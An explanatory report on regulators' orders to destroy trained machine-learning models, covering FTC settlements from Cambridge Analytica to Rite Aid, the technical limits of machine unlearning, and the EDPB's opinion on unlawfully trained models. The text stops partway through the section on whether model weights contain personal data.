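# Model deletion orders (algorithmic disgorgement): what regulators demanded, how compliance is checked, and whether unlearning could replace deletion

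## What a model deletion order is and why deleting the data is not enough

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a trained machine-learning model, not only the data behind it. The US consumer protection and competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued the first one in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. The FTC alleged that the firm had misrepresented how it would use information gathered through a Facebook app. Several more companies have since received such orders. FTC commissioners call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over unlawful profits. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes it as destroying work product made from the data at issue. The original remedy concerns how a company made its model, but litigants have also begun to invoke it against AI systems whose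 use causes harm. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee) treats this second version as a distinct remedy.

A company that obeys an ordinary deletion order erases files. The argument for going further starts from the fact that a trained model retains what it learned from the data after the files are gone. Whether this justifies destroying the whole model depends largely on what regulators have demanded in practice, whether anyone can verify that a company complied, and whether machine unlearning could work instead. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

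Everalbum made Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, between 2017 and 2019 the company took millions of faces from its users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used them to develop its own face recognition technology. It then built the technology into a product that its business brand, Paravision, offered to other firms for security and access control. Everalbum did not give those firms any users' photos. Erasing every photo on its servers would not have changed how well Paravision's product recognised faces.

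### How training turns data into weights

A neural network, the kind of model at issue in most of these disputes, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it. These values are its weights, and training is the process that sets them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the usual procedure. The training program first gives every weight a random value. It draws an example from the dataset, say a picture of a face with a label for the person in it, and computes a score (the loss) for how far the model's answer lies from the label. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

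new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and the learning rate is a small constant. The program repeats this with more examples, usually going through the whole dataset more than once.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. The model can run without the training photos, even on a machine that has never stored them, so erasing the dataset doesn't change the weights. An engineer also can't open the file and cut out the part that came from one person. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that one can identify the 1s and 0s that make up a text file. Even the people who built a model, however, typically don't know which information it retains or where.

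### An average of ten numbers

Suppose a very small model has only one weight, the average of ten numbers: 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 45. They add up to 100, so the weight is 10. The person who supplied the 45 then withdraws it, and the model's owner deletes it from the file. The weight is still 10, although the remaining nine numbers average about 6.1. Anyone who has those nine numbers and the old average can work out the deleted one. The original total was ten times 10, or 100, and subtracting the remaining 55 gives 45.

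Here the owner can easily remove the effect of the 45 by multiplying the average by ten, subtracting 45 and dividing by nine. The result, 55/9, is exactly the average the owner would have had without the 45, and the owner doesn't need the other nine numbers to calculate it.

The same trick works for the first step of training a neural network. If the program uses all *n* examples at once, the first update is based on the average of *n* gradients, one per example. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) shows that one can remove the withdrawn example's contribution by multiplying that average by *n*, subtracting the example's gradient, and dividing by *n* − 1. This no longer works at the second step, because the program computes the new gradients at weights that the withdrawn example helped to produce. Without that example, the weights would have been slightly different,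 and so would the gradients of all the other examples. Subtracting one gradient doesn't correct the others, and the errors carry into every later step.

Randomness in training makes it even harder to remove a record's effect from a model. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training programs draw examples in random order and often run in parallel without strict timing, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. This means there is no single correct set of weights that removing a record should produce. They conclude that no efficient function measures how one added record changed the weights of such a model, and that one can't reverse the change without a copy of the model saved before the record was added. Without that copy, the most convincing approach is to train a new model from scratch without the record. Nearly all later work on unlearning uses this retrained model as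 its standard of comparison.

Five years later, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) still found no way to cleanly identify and delete a specific training example from a model's weights, and judged retraining often too expensive for the largest models. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also gives cost as the reason to look for shortcuts, since retraining removes the data exactly but few developers can afford to do it for each deletion request. Researchers have built methods that reduce the cost or approximate the result, but none can simply subtract an example from a model, as one can subtract a value from an average.

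### Memorisation and diffuse influence

Sometimes a model's weights retain a particular record closely enough for the model to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Lemley and Cooper use the word in a technical sense. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most openings have many plausible continuations, but in a memorised passage most of the probability goes to one. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has released, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", it continued with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, and the correct token had a very large share of the probability at each step. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted the entire book, more than 300 pages, from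 the same model nearly verbatim.

Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A model may have memorised a text that nobody has extracted. An output that matches a text doesn't necessarily show memorisation, because short matches happen by chance and the prompt may already contain the matching words. Researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes much longer matches alleged in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper alleged that ChatGPT, given the start of an article, produced hundreds of words of the rest with only scattered changes.

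Language models don't have room to memorise most of their training data in this way. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes training hundreds of small language models, some of them on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, so anything the model retains must be memorised. The paper estimates that such models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. It also mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If that figure holds at that size (the largest model trained for the paper had 1.5 billion weights), the larger model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in two thousand of the raw text. But some records are memorised much more than others. Earlier experiments, summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that extractable memorisation grows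 with the size of the model and the number of times a record recurs in the data. A model may therefore retain nearly all of a widely copied novel but nothing extractable from an obscure web page.

That web page, along with millions of others, still slightly adjusted the weights in ways that improved the model's grammar or other abilities. Most records influence a model in this diffuse way. A face recognition model, for example, learns which differences between faces distinguish one person from another. Perhaps nobody could recover a single Ever user's portrait from Everalbum's model, but those portraits could still have made it better at recognising strangers.

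Memorisation and diffuse influence call for different remedies. If the harm is that a stranger might recover someone's private record, it is enough to remove what the model has memorised. If the harm is that a company profited from data it had no right to use, the diffuse influence has to be removed too, because that is what the company gained. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, took the second view of the Everalbum case, arguing that letting a company keep using such a model is much like letting it keep the gains of improper conduct. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction because the agency's earlier settlements with Facebook and YouTube had not required those firms to destroy their algorithms, as Digiday noted in *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their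 algorithms*.

The wording of the remedy fits Chopra's view. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, "Affected Work Product" covers any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data. This definition depends on how a model was developed, regardless of whether it can reproduce any of the photos or how much they improved it.

### Copies, embeddings and derived models

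Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and a model is seldom a single file, because developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. Developers can restart training from a checkpoint saved before the disputed data came in, but any checkpoint saved afterwards is another copy of what the regulator wants deleted. Taking a model out of service doesn't delete any of these copies. In Marketplace's *What does it mean to "destroy" an algorithm?* (2022), Kate Kaye, a reporter who followed the early orders, said that companies switch models off every day, but that deleting them is different and harder when data and models run through many parts of a business.

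A face embedding is data about one person's face, which Everalbum described to its users as "a string of numbers" that its software created by analysing their photos. Deleting the photo does not delete the embedding. A company that deletes every embedding but keeps the model can still compute new ones from the next photos it receives. The FTC therefore listed photos, embeddings and models separately in the Everalbum order, and required the company to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted each of them.

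Developers also make derived models from existing ones. The most common method is fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data that starts from the old weights and so keeps the influence of the earlier training data. Fine-tuning can also reveal memorised text that was previously hidden. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from the model's earlier training, not from the data Rando had added. Developers may also compress a model or merge it with another. In distillation, they train a second model on the outputs of the first, so that the second acquires some of the first one's skill without its developers using the original data or weights.

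The same things can happen to the average of ten numbers. Someone could round it, average it with a figure from elsewhere, or ask the owner for it and write down the answer. If the owner then deletes the 45, the other nine numbers and the average, the 45 will still affect whatever those people do with their figures. How far a deletion order reaches along such a chain is a hard legal and technical question.

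A developer may still build a similar model from data it obtained lawfully. Kaye compared the algorithm to a recipe, saying the company can write a new one as long as it uses permitted ingredients.

### The legal setting

The FTC acts here under section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Its complaint against Everalbum had two counts of deception: the company had misled users about their control over face recognition, and had kept their photos after telling them that deactivating an account would delete them. Neither count charged the training itself as a violation, so the order to destroy the models rests on the agency's claim to a broad choice of remedies. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who championed this remedy, said the authority for it comes from the power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" (quoted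 by the law firm Mintz, 2024). The agency's other tools are limited. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), which covers a settlement over a dating site's sharing of photos, notes that the FTC can't fine a company for some first offences.

Everalbum settled by consent order, a binding order that a company accepts, usually without admitting the allegations. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied them, and it waived its right to have a court review the order. The FTC opened the agreement to public comment for 30 days, after which it could make the order final. Any later violation could then bring civil penalties. Such a settlement gives the company certainty and the FTC a quick remedy, but no judge decides whether the FTC may order a model destroyed, or how much of one.

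In the European Union, national regulators called supervisory authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does. They think that destroying a whole model at one person's request, when the data of thousands of others also shaped it, would probably stretch the article too far. The Everalbum order responded to the company's conduct towards its users at large rather than to an individual's erasure request.

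## What the FTC ordered companies to delete, 2019 to 2026

Cambridge Analytica wanted personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users to profile and target voters, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*. The Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica* reports that the firm filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 therefore ruled on an unopposed motion, while the model deletion orders that followed were settlements.

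The FTC gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to destroy the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations", that originated from it in whole or in part. The firm had thirty days to confirm this in a sworn statement. If a regulator such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office was holding the material, the ten days would begin only when the firm got it back. The firm also had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything that originated from it, but it didn't have to ask them to delete their copies. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, settled separately and also had to delete any work product that came from the data.

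The main terms of this order and the later settlements are below. The Alexa order is included for contrast because it let Amazon keep its models.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Models the company had to destroy, and the deadline | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users about the data an app collected | Algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from the data; 10 days | None |
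| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Models developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric data; 90 days | None |
| Kurbo and WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Models developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from the Kurbo program; 90 days | $1.5 million |
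| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data without parental consent and left compliance to schools | Models developed "in whole or in part" with children's data collected without consent or school authorisation; 90 days | $6 million, suspended |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff review customers' videos and secured accounts poorly | "Reasonably identifiable" models developed from staff review of older videos, unless deletion is technically infeasible; 90 days | $5.8 million |
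| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honour deletion requests | None | $25 million |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Models derived "in whole or in part" from shoppers' images; 45 days | None in the court's order |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold users' browsing data | Products or algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot derived from the data | $16.5 million |

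The size of a company's payment had little to do with whether it had to delete a model. Amazon kept its Alexa models despite paying the most, while Everalbum had to delete its face recognition models but paid nothing. The National Law Review's *FTC Announces $16.5 Million Settlement Against UK Service Provider* reported Avast's payment, and Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* reported Ring's. Under the FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order* (2023), Edmodo owes its $6 million penalty only if its sworn financial statements turn out to be materially false.

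The government could seek civil penalties from Kurbo, Edmodo and Amazon because it accused them of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) Rule, which requires a company to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Everalbum faced only deception charges under the FTC Act.

### "In whole or in part"

Most of the orders reuse the phrase "in whole or in part", which sets no minimum for how much of a model's data must have been improperly collected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the case against Kurbo, a weight-management app for children, teenagers and families, as the first in which the FTC demanded model deletion for a children's privacy violation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read the settlement as requiring the companies to delete an entire model even if they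 had lawfully collected most of the data behind it. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users who had signed up as over 13 later changed their birthdates to younger ages. If the companies had trained a model on every user's food and weight records, the data from those few hundred children would have been enough to require its deletion.

Because the definition depends on how a company developed a model, changing the weights afterwards cannot exempt the model. On a literal reading, Everalbum could not have satisfied its order by making its models unlearn the users' faces. The same reading would require deleting the average of ten numbers, even though subtracting the 45 corrects it exactly. A checkpoint from before the disputed data came in would fall outside the definition, since the company developed that version without the data.

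Whether a company can keep a model by getting users' consent depends on the order. The FTC allowed Everalbum to keep the face embeddings of users who gave express consent within 90 days. The order's clause on models has no such exception, so Everalbum had to destroy any model built with Ever users' photos, even if all of those users later consented.

Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, got a narrower definition. In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the affected models are those developed with children's data that the company collected "without Verifiable Parental Consent or School Authorization". Edmodo could therefore keep a model built only from data it gathered with permission. If it obtained consent within 60 days for accounts it already held, it could also keep their data, but apparently not the models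 developed with that data, because the definition depends on how the data was first collected. The definition also excludes services that Edmodo provided to foreign government customers, so it does not cover models trained only on data from pupils using those services.

The Kurbo wording is broader than the FTC's summary of it. The agency told the public that the companies had to destroy work product that used illegally collected data. But *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, quotes a definition that covers any model developed in whole or in part with personal information from children in the Kurbo program, including children whose parents had properly consented.

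### Two Amazon settlements

Ring makes home security cameras, and Amazon bought it in February 2018. Its employees and contractors had watched customers' videos and, for research and development, added labels that a model could learn from. The FTC announced that Ring would have to delete "data, models, and algorithms derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed". The deletion clause in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) is less strict than the announcement.

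The Ring order's deletion clause covers only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as products of the company's review of videos collected before 1 March 2018. A company with poor records may therefore avoid deletion because it can't tell which recordings went into which model, although the wording also means that companies don't have to destroy models on mere suspicion. Everalbum's definition has no such qualification, so a model trained on its users' photos was subject to deletion whether or not the company's records showed it.

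Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible". Its chief executive had to identify the model within 90 days, swear that deletion was infeasible and give a reasonable explanation, relying on personal knowledge or on experts. The order doesn't define technical infeasibility, and it is unclear what would qualify, since deleting a file from one's own server is seldom difficult. Perhaps the parties meant models already running inside customers' cameras, or models that a larger system needs in order to work. The clause doesn't require Ring to stop using a model that it cannot delete.

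Amazon did better still in the case over Alexa, its voice assistant. The complaint alleged that Amazon had misrepresented how it deleted voice transcripts and location data, failed to delete children's information when parents asked, and kept that information longer than it needed. The FTC said the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable database for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children", the same sort of gain that Chopra had wanted Everalbum to forfeit.

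The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bars Amazon from using information it has deleted to create or improve any "Data Product", but "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data Product created prior to" the deletion. So if Alexa's speech recognition had already been trained on a child's recording, Amazon had to delete the recording but could keep using the trained system. The *Stipulated Order* (2023) that Judge Tana Lin signed in July 2023 has the same wording.

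"Data Product" is an unusually broad term. It covers models, inferences, programming interfaces and even "services or other products that incorporate, or are improved or enhanced by, such data". If the FTC had required Amazon to delete everything under this definition, Amazon might have had to destroy much of Alexa, which may be why the parties agreed on something milder. The signed version also contains a careless drafting error. The bar on later use applies to deletions under sections I, IV(A) and IV(B), but sections IV(A) and IV(B) concern public notices. The drafters evidently meant III(A) and III(B), which contain the duties to delete on request.

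Ring's order is meant to remove the benefit of past misuse, with some exceptions. The Alexa order bars the company from benefiting further from data it has deleted and otherwise relies on the $25 million penalty.

### Who must obey, and what a company may keep

The Everalbum order applies to the company and its successors, to its officers, agents and employees, and to "all other persons in active concert or participation with any of them", provided they have actual notice of the order. This wording is standard in injunctions, and the other orders use close variants. Neither a firm that bought Everalbum nor an engineer who knew about the order and still worked for the company could have kept the models.

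The formula less clearly covers a customer that had licensed Paravision's face recognition and held a copy of the model on its own machines, because buying a product in the ordinary way is not obviously "active concert". Everalbum had to give copies of the order to its directors, relevant managers and any successor business, but the order did not require it to notify customers or ask them to delete anything. Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, had to name the people who had received its data.

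The orders also leave some doubt about which derived models they cover. If Everalbum's engineers had fine-tuned a new model from the old weights, they would have developed it at least partly with the same photos, so the definition should apply. Distillation is a harder case. Developers can distill a model without handling any photos, so a lawyer could argue that they did not develop it "using" biometric information. The Cambridge Analytica order refers instead to material that "originated" from the data, and the Rite Aid order to models "derived" from images. Both words more easily cover models built from other models, though none of the three orders defines the verb it uses.

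The Everalbum and Edmodo orders also let each company keep and disclose material, including models, that it would otherwise have to destroy. This applies if a government agency requests the material or the law requires it, including under rules on "the safeguarding of evidence in pending litigation". Users who sue over the misuse of their photos may well want the model as evidence, and a company that destroyed it could be in trouble with the court.

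A 90-day deadline can therefore last as long as a lawsuit. In its sworn statement, the company must describe what it is keeping and name the specific law, court order or agency that prevents deletion. When the obligation to keep the material ends, the company has 30 days to destroy it and swear that it has done so. The exception allows a company to retain and disclose a model, but does not mention using it. The Ring and Rite Aid orders have a shorter exception, requiring deletion "unless prohibited by law".

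### Rite Aid and the misuse of a model

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to identify customers it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had used the technology unfairly, whereas its Everalbum complaint rested on broken promises about data. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the agency faulted the chain for failing to test the system's accuracy, enforce image quality standards, train staff properly or address the risk that errors would fall more heavily on some groups, such as people of a particular race or gender. The FTC also charged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order on information security.

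The FTC announced its settlement with Rite Aid in December 2023, and a federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) the following February. The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores, pharmacies and online shops for five years. The company had 45 days to destroy all photos and videos of consumers that it had "used or collected" in operating such a system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

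This brings the remedy closer to the second version that Lee describes, in which a regulator orders a model destroyed because its use does harm. But the clause still identifies models by the data behind them. Suppose a supplier had trained a facial recognition model on other people's faces before Rite Aid started using it. Even if that model mistook an innocent shopper for a thief, it did not derive from Rite Aid's photos, so on the most natural reading the company had no duty to destroy it. The clause more clearly covers the stored images of shoppers, the data computed from them, and any model that someone later trained or adjusted with them.

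The rest of the order restricts the model's use more directly. Apart from the five-year ban, Rite Aid may not run a biometric surveillance system on customers without a written risk assessment and tests at least once a year. It must measure whether the error rate varies with traits such as race, sex or age, and it must not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. The assessment must also cover where the system's training data came from and how its developers collected it. These duties would apply to a supplier's model even if no one had trained it on Rite Aid's images.

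The order also went further than earlier orders in dealing with copies. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify every third party, other than government entities, that had received the images or anything derived from them. It then had to send each one the complaint and the order, state in writing that the FTC alleged the information had been used unfairly, instruct it to delete the images and any derived models, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC.

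An instruction from Rite Aid is weaker than an order from the FTC. If a supplier refused, Rite Aid would not be in breach, because it had promised only to ask and to report the answer. The order would bind the supplier only if it was in active concert or participation with Rite Aid. Still, the FTC would learn from the replies which companies had copies and had declined to delete them, and those companies could no longer claim ignorance. The arrangement did not cover police forces, although the order recognises elsewhere that Rite Aid might pass matches on to law enforcement.

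### Companies that sold data

The other 2024 orders concern businesses whose product was the data itself. Avast, a maker of antivirus software, sold its users' browsing data to more than 100 buyers through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. When the FTC announced the proposed order, it listed a term headed "Data and Model Deletion", which required Avast to delete the browsing data it had transferred to Jumpshot and "any products or algorithms Jumpshot derived from that data". When the FTC announced the final settlement, it left out the word "Jumpshot" and described the settlement as covering any products or algorithms derived from the data.

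The buyers of Avast's browsing data may have trained their own models on it, but the FTC's *Decision and Order* names only two Avast companies and Jumpshot as parties. A buyer's model could be "derived from that data" and still be something that Avast has no power to delete. The FTC did require Avast to tell consumers that it had sold their browsing data without their consent.

X-Mode, later renamed Outlogic, sold people's location data. The FTC charged that until May 2023 the company had failed to remove sensitive locations from the raw data it sold. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* reports that the settlement required the company to delete models, algorithms and derived data created from its earlier location data. It could keep the location data if it obtained consumers' consent, removed their identities or otherwise made the data non-sensitive.

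InMarket, which combined location records with other data to target advertisements, accepted a similar term. The FTC alleged that the company had not fully told consumers how it would use their location, and required it to destroy its past location data and "any products produced from this data" unless consumers consented. "Products" is broader than "models" and, in an advertising business, would naturally include a list of people classified by where they go, even if no trained model produced it.

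These clauses let InMarket keep its data and products if it got consumers' permission afterward, whereas Everalbum had to destroy its models regardless of what users later agreed to. This gives consumers a say but weakens the penalty for not asking them first.

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

Support for model deletion once crossed party lines. A Republican, Joseph Simons, chaired the FTC when it issued the Cambridge Analytica order. The commissioners voted 4 to 0 to finalise the Everalbum settlement and 5 to 0 to send the Kurbo case to the Department of Justice. The Avast settlement passed 3 to 0 in 2024, but two commissioners did not vote.

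In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". The review covers every model deletion order. In December 2025 the agency used this mandate to withdraw an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service.

The Rytr order dated only from December 2024. It had banned the company from offering any service for generating consumer reviews, on the theory that customers could use it to post fake reviews in bulk. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented, and by December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts much of the reasoning in those dissents. One count of the complaint had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. The commissioners rejected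 this count because Rytr had supplied no deceptive material itself, its tool had legitimate uses such as drafting an honest review, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any customer posting a fake one. They also rejected the unfairness count, finding that the complaint showed no likely substantial injury and did not properly weigh the service's benefits.

The commissioners therefore concluded that Rytr had broken no law and that the order burdened innovation without protecting anyone. Their argument does not extend easily to the model deletion orders because it depends on a flaw in the Rytr complaint. They also said that companies that use AI to break the law should still answer for it. Everalbum's alleged broken promises to its own users are a much more conventional violation. Rite Aid might be a closer parallel because the FTC also relied on unfairness there, but the commissioners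 would have to conclude that the FTC pleaded the harm to shoppers as poorly as it pleaded the harm from Rytr's reviews.

The procedure for undoing an order depends on who issued it. The FTC can reopen its own orders, including Everalbum's, if conditions have changed or the public interest requires it. It must normally give the company notice and 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived those rights. Federal courts entered the Kurbo, Edmodo and Ring orders, so the government would have to ask a judge to undo them. In August 2026, as part of a settlement with TikTok, the Department of Justice asked a court in California to vacate a March 2019 children's privacy order against TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly (PPC Land, *TikTok pays $400 million*).

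Neither case involved a model deletion order. Rytr had agreed to stop offering a service, and the Musical.ly order came eight months before the FTC first demanded that a company destroy its algorithms. It is unclear whether the review has led the government to change any of the model deletion orders. A change now would have limited effect on the models, because the deadlines for destroying them passed long ago, but it could still release companies from continuing duties. The Everalbum order runs for twenty years, and Rite Aid's ban on facial recognition runs for five.

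The FTC's attitude to new cases has also changed. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports a speech on 30 March 2026 by Mark Meador, one of the two commissioners listed on the Rytr decision. Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said all options were on the table, but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

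On the same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices. It required no payment or data deletion, although Clarifai, the facial recognition firm that had received OkCupid users' photos, deleted them anyway. Hughes and Whitford also point out that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion. The Disney settlement contrasts more sharply with earlier cases, because Kurbo and Edmodo had both accepted model deletion clauses under the same children's privacy rule.

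Two settlements are weak evidence of a policy, however. A regulator has no reason to include a model deletion clause if the company never trained a model on the data, and in the OkCupid case, that remedy might have made more sense against the firm that received the photos. Meador's remark is better evidence of the agency's thinking because it was about the remedy in general.

In June 2026 the FTC settled with Kochava, another seller of location data, through a *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, compares the order unfavourably with the X-Mode order of 2024. It argues that the FTC narrowed the definition of a sensitive location, did not ban the use of sensitive data, and did not explicitly prohibit the company from keeping data indefinitely. None of these criticisms concerns models. The FTC has clearly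 become more reluctant to order deletion, but the Kochava, OkCupid and Disney settlements do not show whether it has written a model clause into any order since January 2025.

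## What European regulators have ordered, and what they say they could order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists what a European supervisory authority may do when an organisation breaks the rules, whereas the FTC bases model deletion on a general discretion over remedies. Under point (d), the authority can order the organisation to bring its processing of personal data into line with the regulation, in a specified way and by a specified date. Under point (f), it can limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. Under point (g), it can order the erasure of personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that an authority may do this even if nobody affected has asked. The authority can also issue warnings and fines.

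"Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with personal data, including storing it and training a model on it. But Article 58(2) doesn't mention models, so an authority that wants one destroyed has to argue that one of the listed powers allows this. The most direct basis is point (g), because if the weights contain personal data, erasing the data can mean erasing the weights. Otherwise, the authority has to present destruction as a way of correcting the processing under point (d), which is harder once training is over. The European debate has therefore been largely about whether weights contain personal data. The FTC could mostly ignore that question because its orders define the affected models by how a company developed them.

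### The EDPB's opinion on unlawfully trained models

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate, what should happen to a model whose developer had trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. The Board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which contains the clearest European claim to a power to order model deletion. Under the opinion, an authority that finds an infringement may impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

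The order must also be proportionate. The Board tells authorities to consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider alternatives such as retraining. Under the FTC's Kurbo order, data from a few hundred children was enough to require a model's destruction. A European authority would probably treat such a small share of the data as a reason not to destroy the model, and would first ask whether the company could retrain it without those children's data.

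For point (g), the main question is whether the model is anonymous. Under the GDPR, personal data is information about someone who has been or could be identified, and the law does not cover anonymous information. The EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. It must also consider people with direct access to the weights and the possibility that the model leaks.

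The Board considers some models non-anonymous by design, such as one fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice, or one built to answer questions about particular people with data from its training set. For other models, the developer has to produce evidence of anonymity. Slides from the EDPB (2025) secretariat describe the bar as high. A language model trained on the open web may have trouble meeting it, because the test applies to each person separately and models tend to memorise text that recurs often. If the model memorised a politician's biography that was copied across hundreds of sites, that could be enough to make it non-anonymous, even if it retained nothing about almost everyone else.

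The EDPB then considers three scenarios. In the first, a developer deploys its own model, which retains personal data. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data would normally stop the developer from using that data in deployment too. Without such an order, whether the use is lawful depends on the case. If the developer relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected, it must count the unlawful training against itself.

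In the second scenario, another company deploys the model. That company can't simply plead ignorance, because an authority will ask whether it checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. The developer may also have to notify the company of any erasure, though notification alone doesn't make the company delete its own copy. The GDPR already contains a notification duty, whereas the FTC had to write one into the Rite Aid order.

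In the third scenario, a developer trains a model unlawfully but anonymizes it before anyone deploys it. If the developer can show that operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it.

The European position differs most from the FTC's in the third scenario, where a company in Everalbum's situation might keep its face recognition model, including whatever users' photos had contributed to it, if it could prove the model was anonymous. This also gives developers a legal reason to try machine unlearning, since removing what a model has memorised could take the model outside the GDPR.

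The opinion is not entirely clear on whether an authority can order the destruction of a model that contains no personal data. In discussing the third scenario, the Board says that authorities may still impose corrective measures on the original training, and refers back to the passage that lists erasing the model among those measures. This could be read as allowing such an order. The more natural reading is that the authority may punish the training but must leave the anonymous model alone, since otherwise the unlawful training would affect the model's later operation after all.

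### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had already argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models store no personal data. By its reasoning, nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, although people keep their rights over what a chatbot receives and produces. Developers must still obey the GDPR during training, but a breach then does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. If this is right, a language model contains no personal data that an authority could order erased under point (g).

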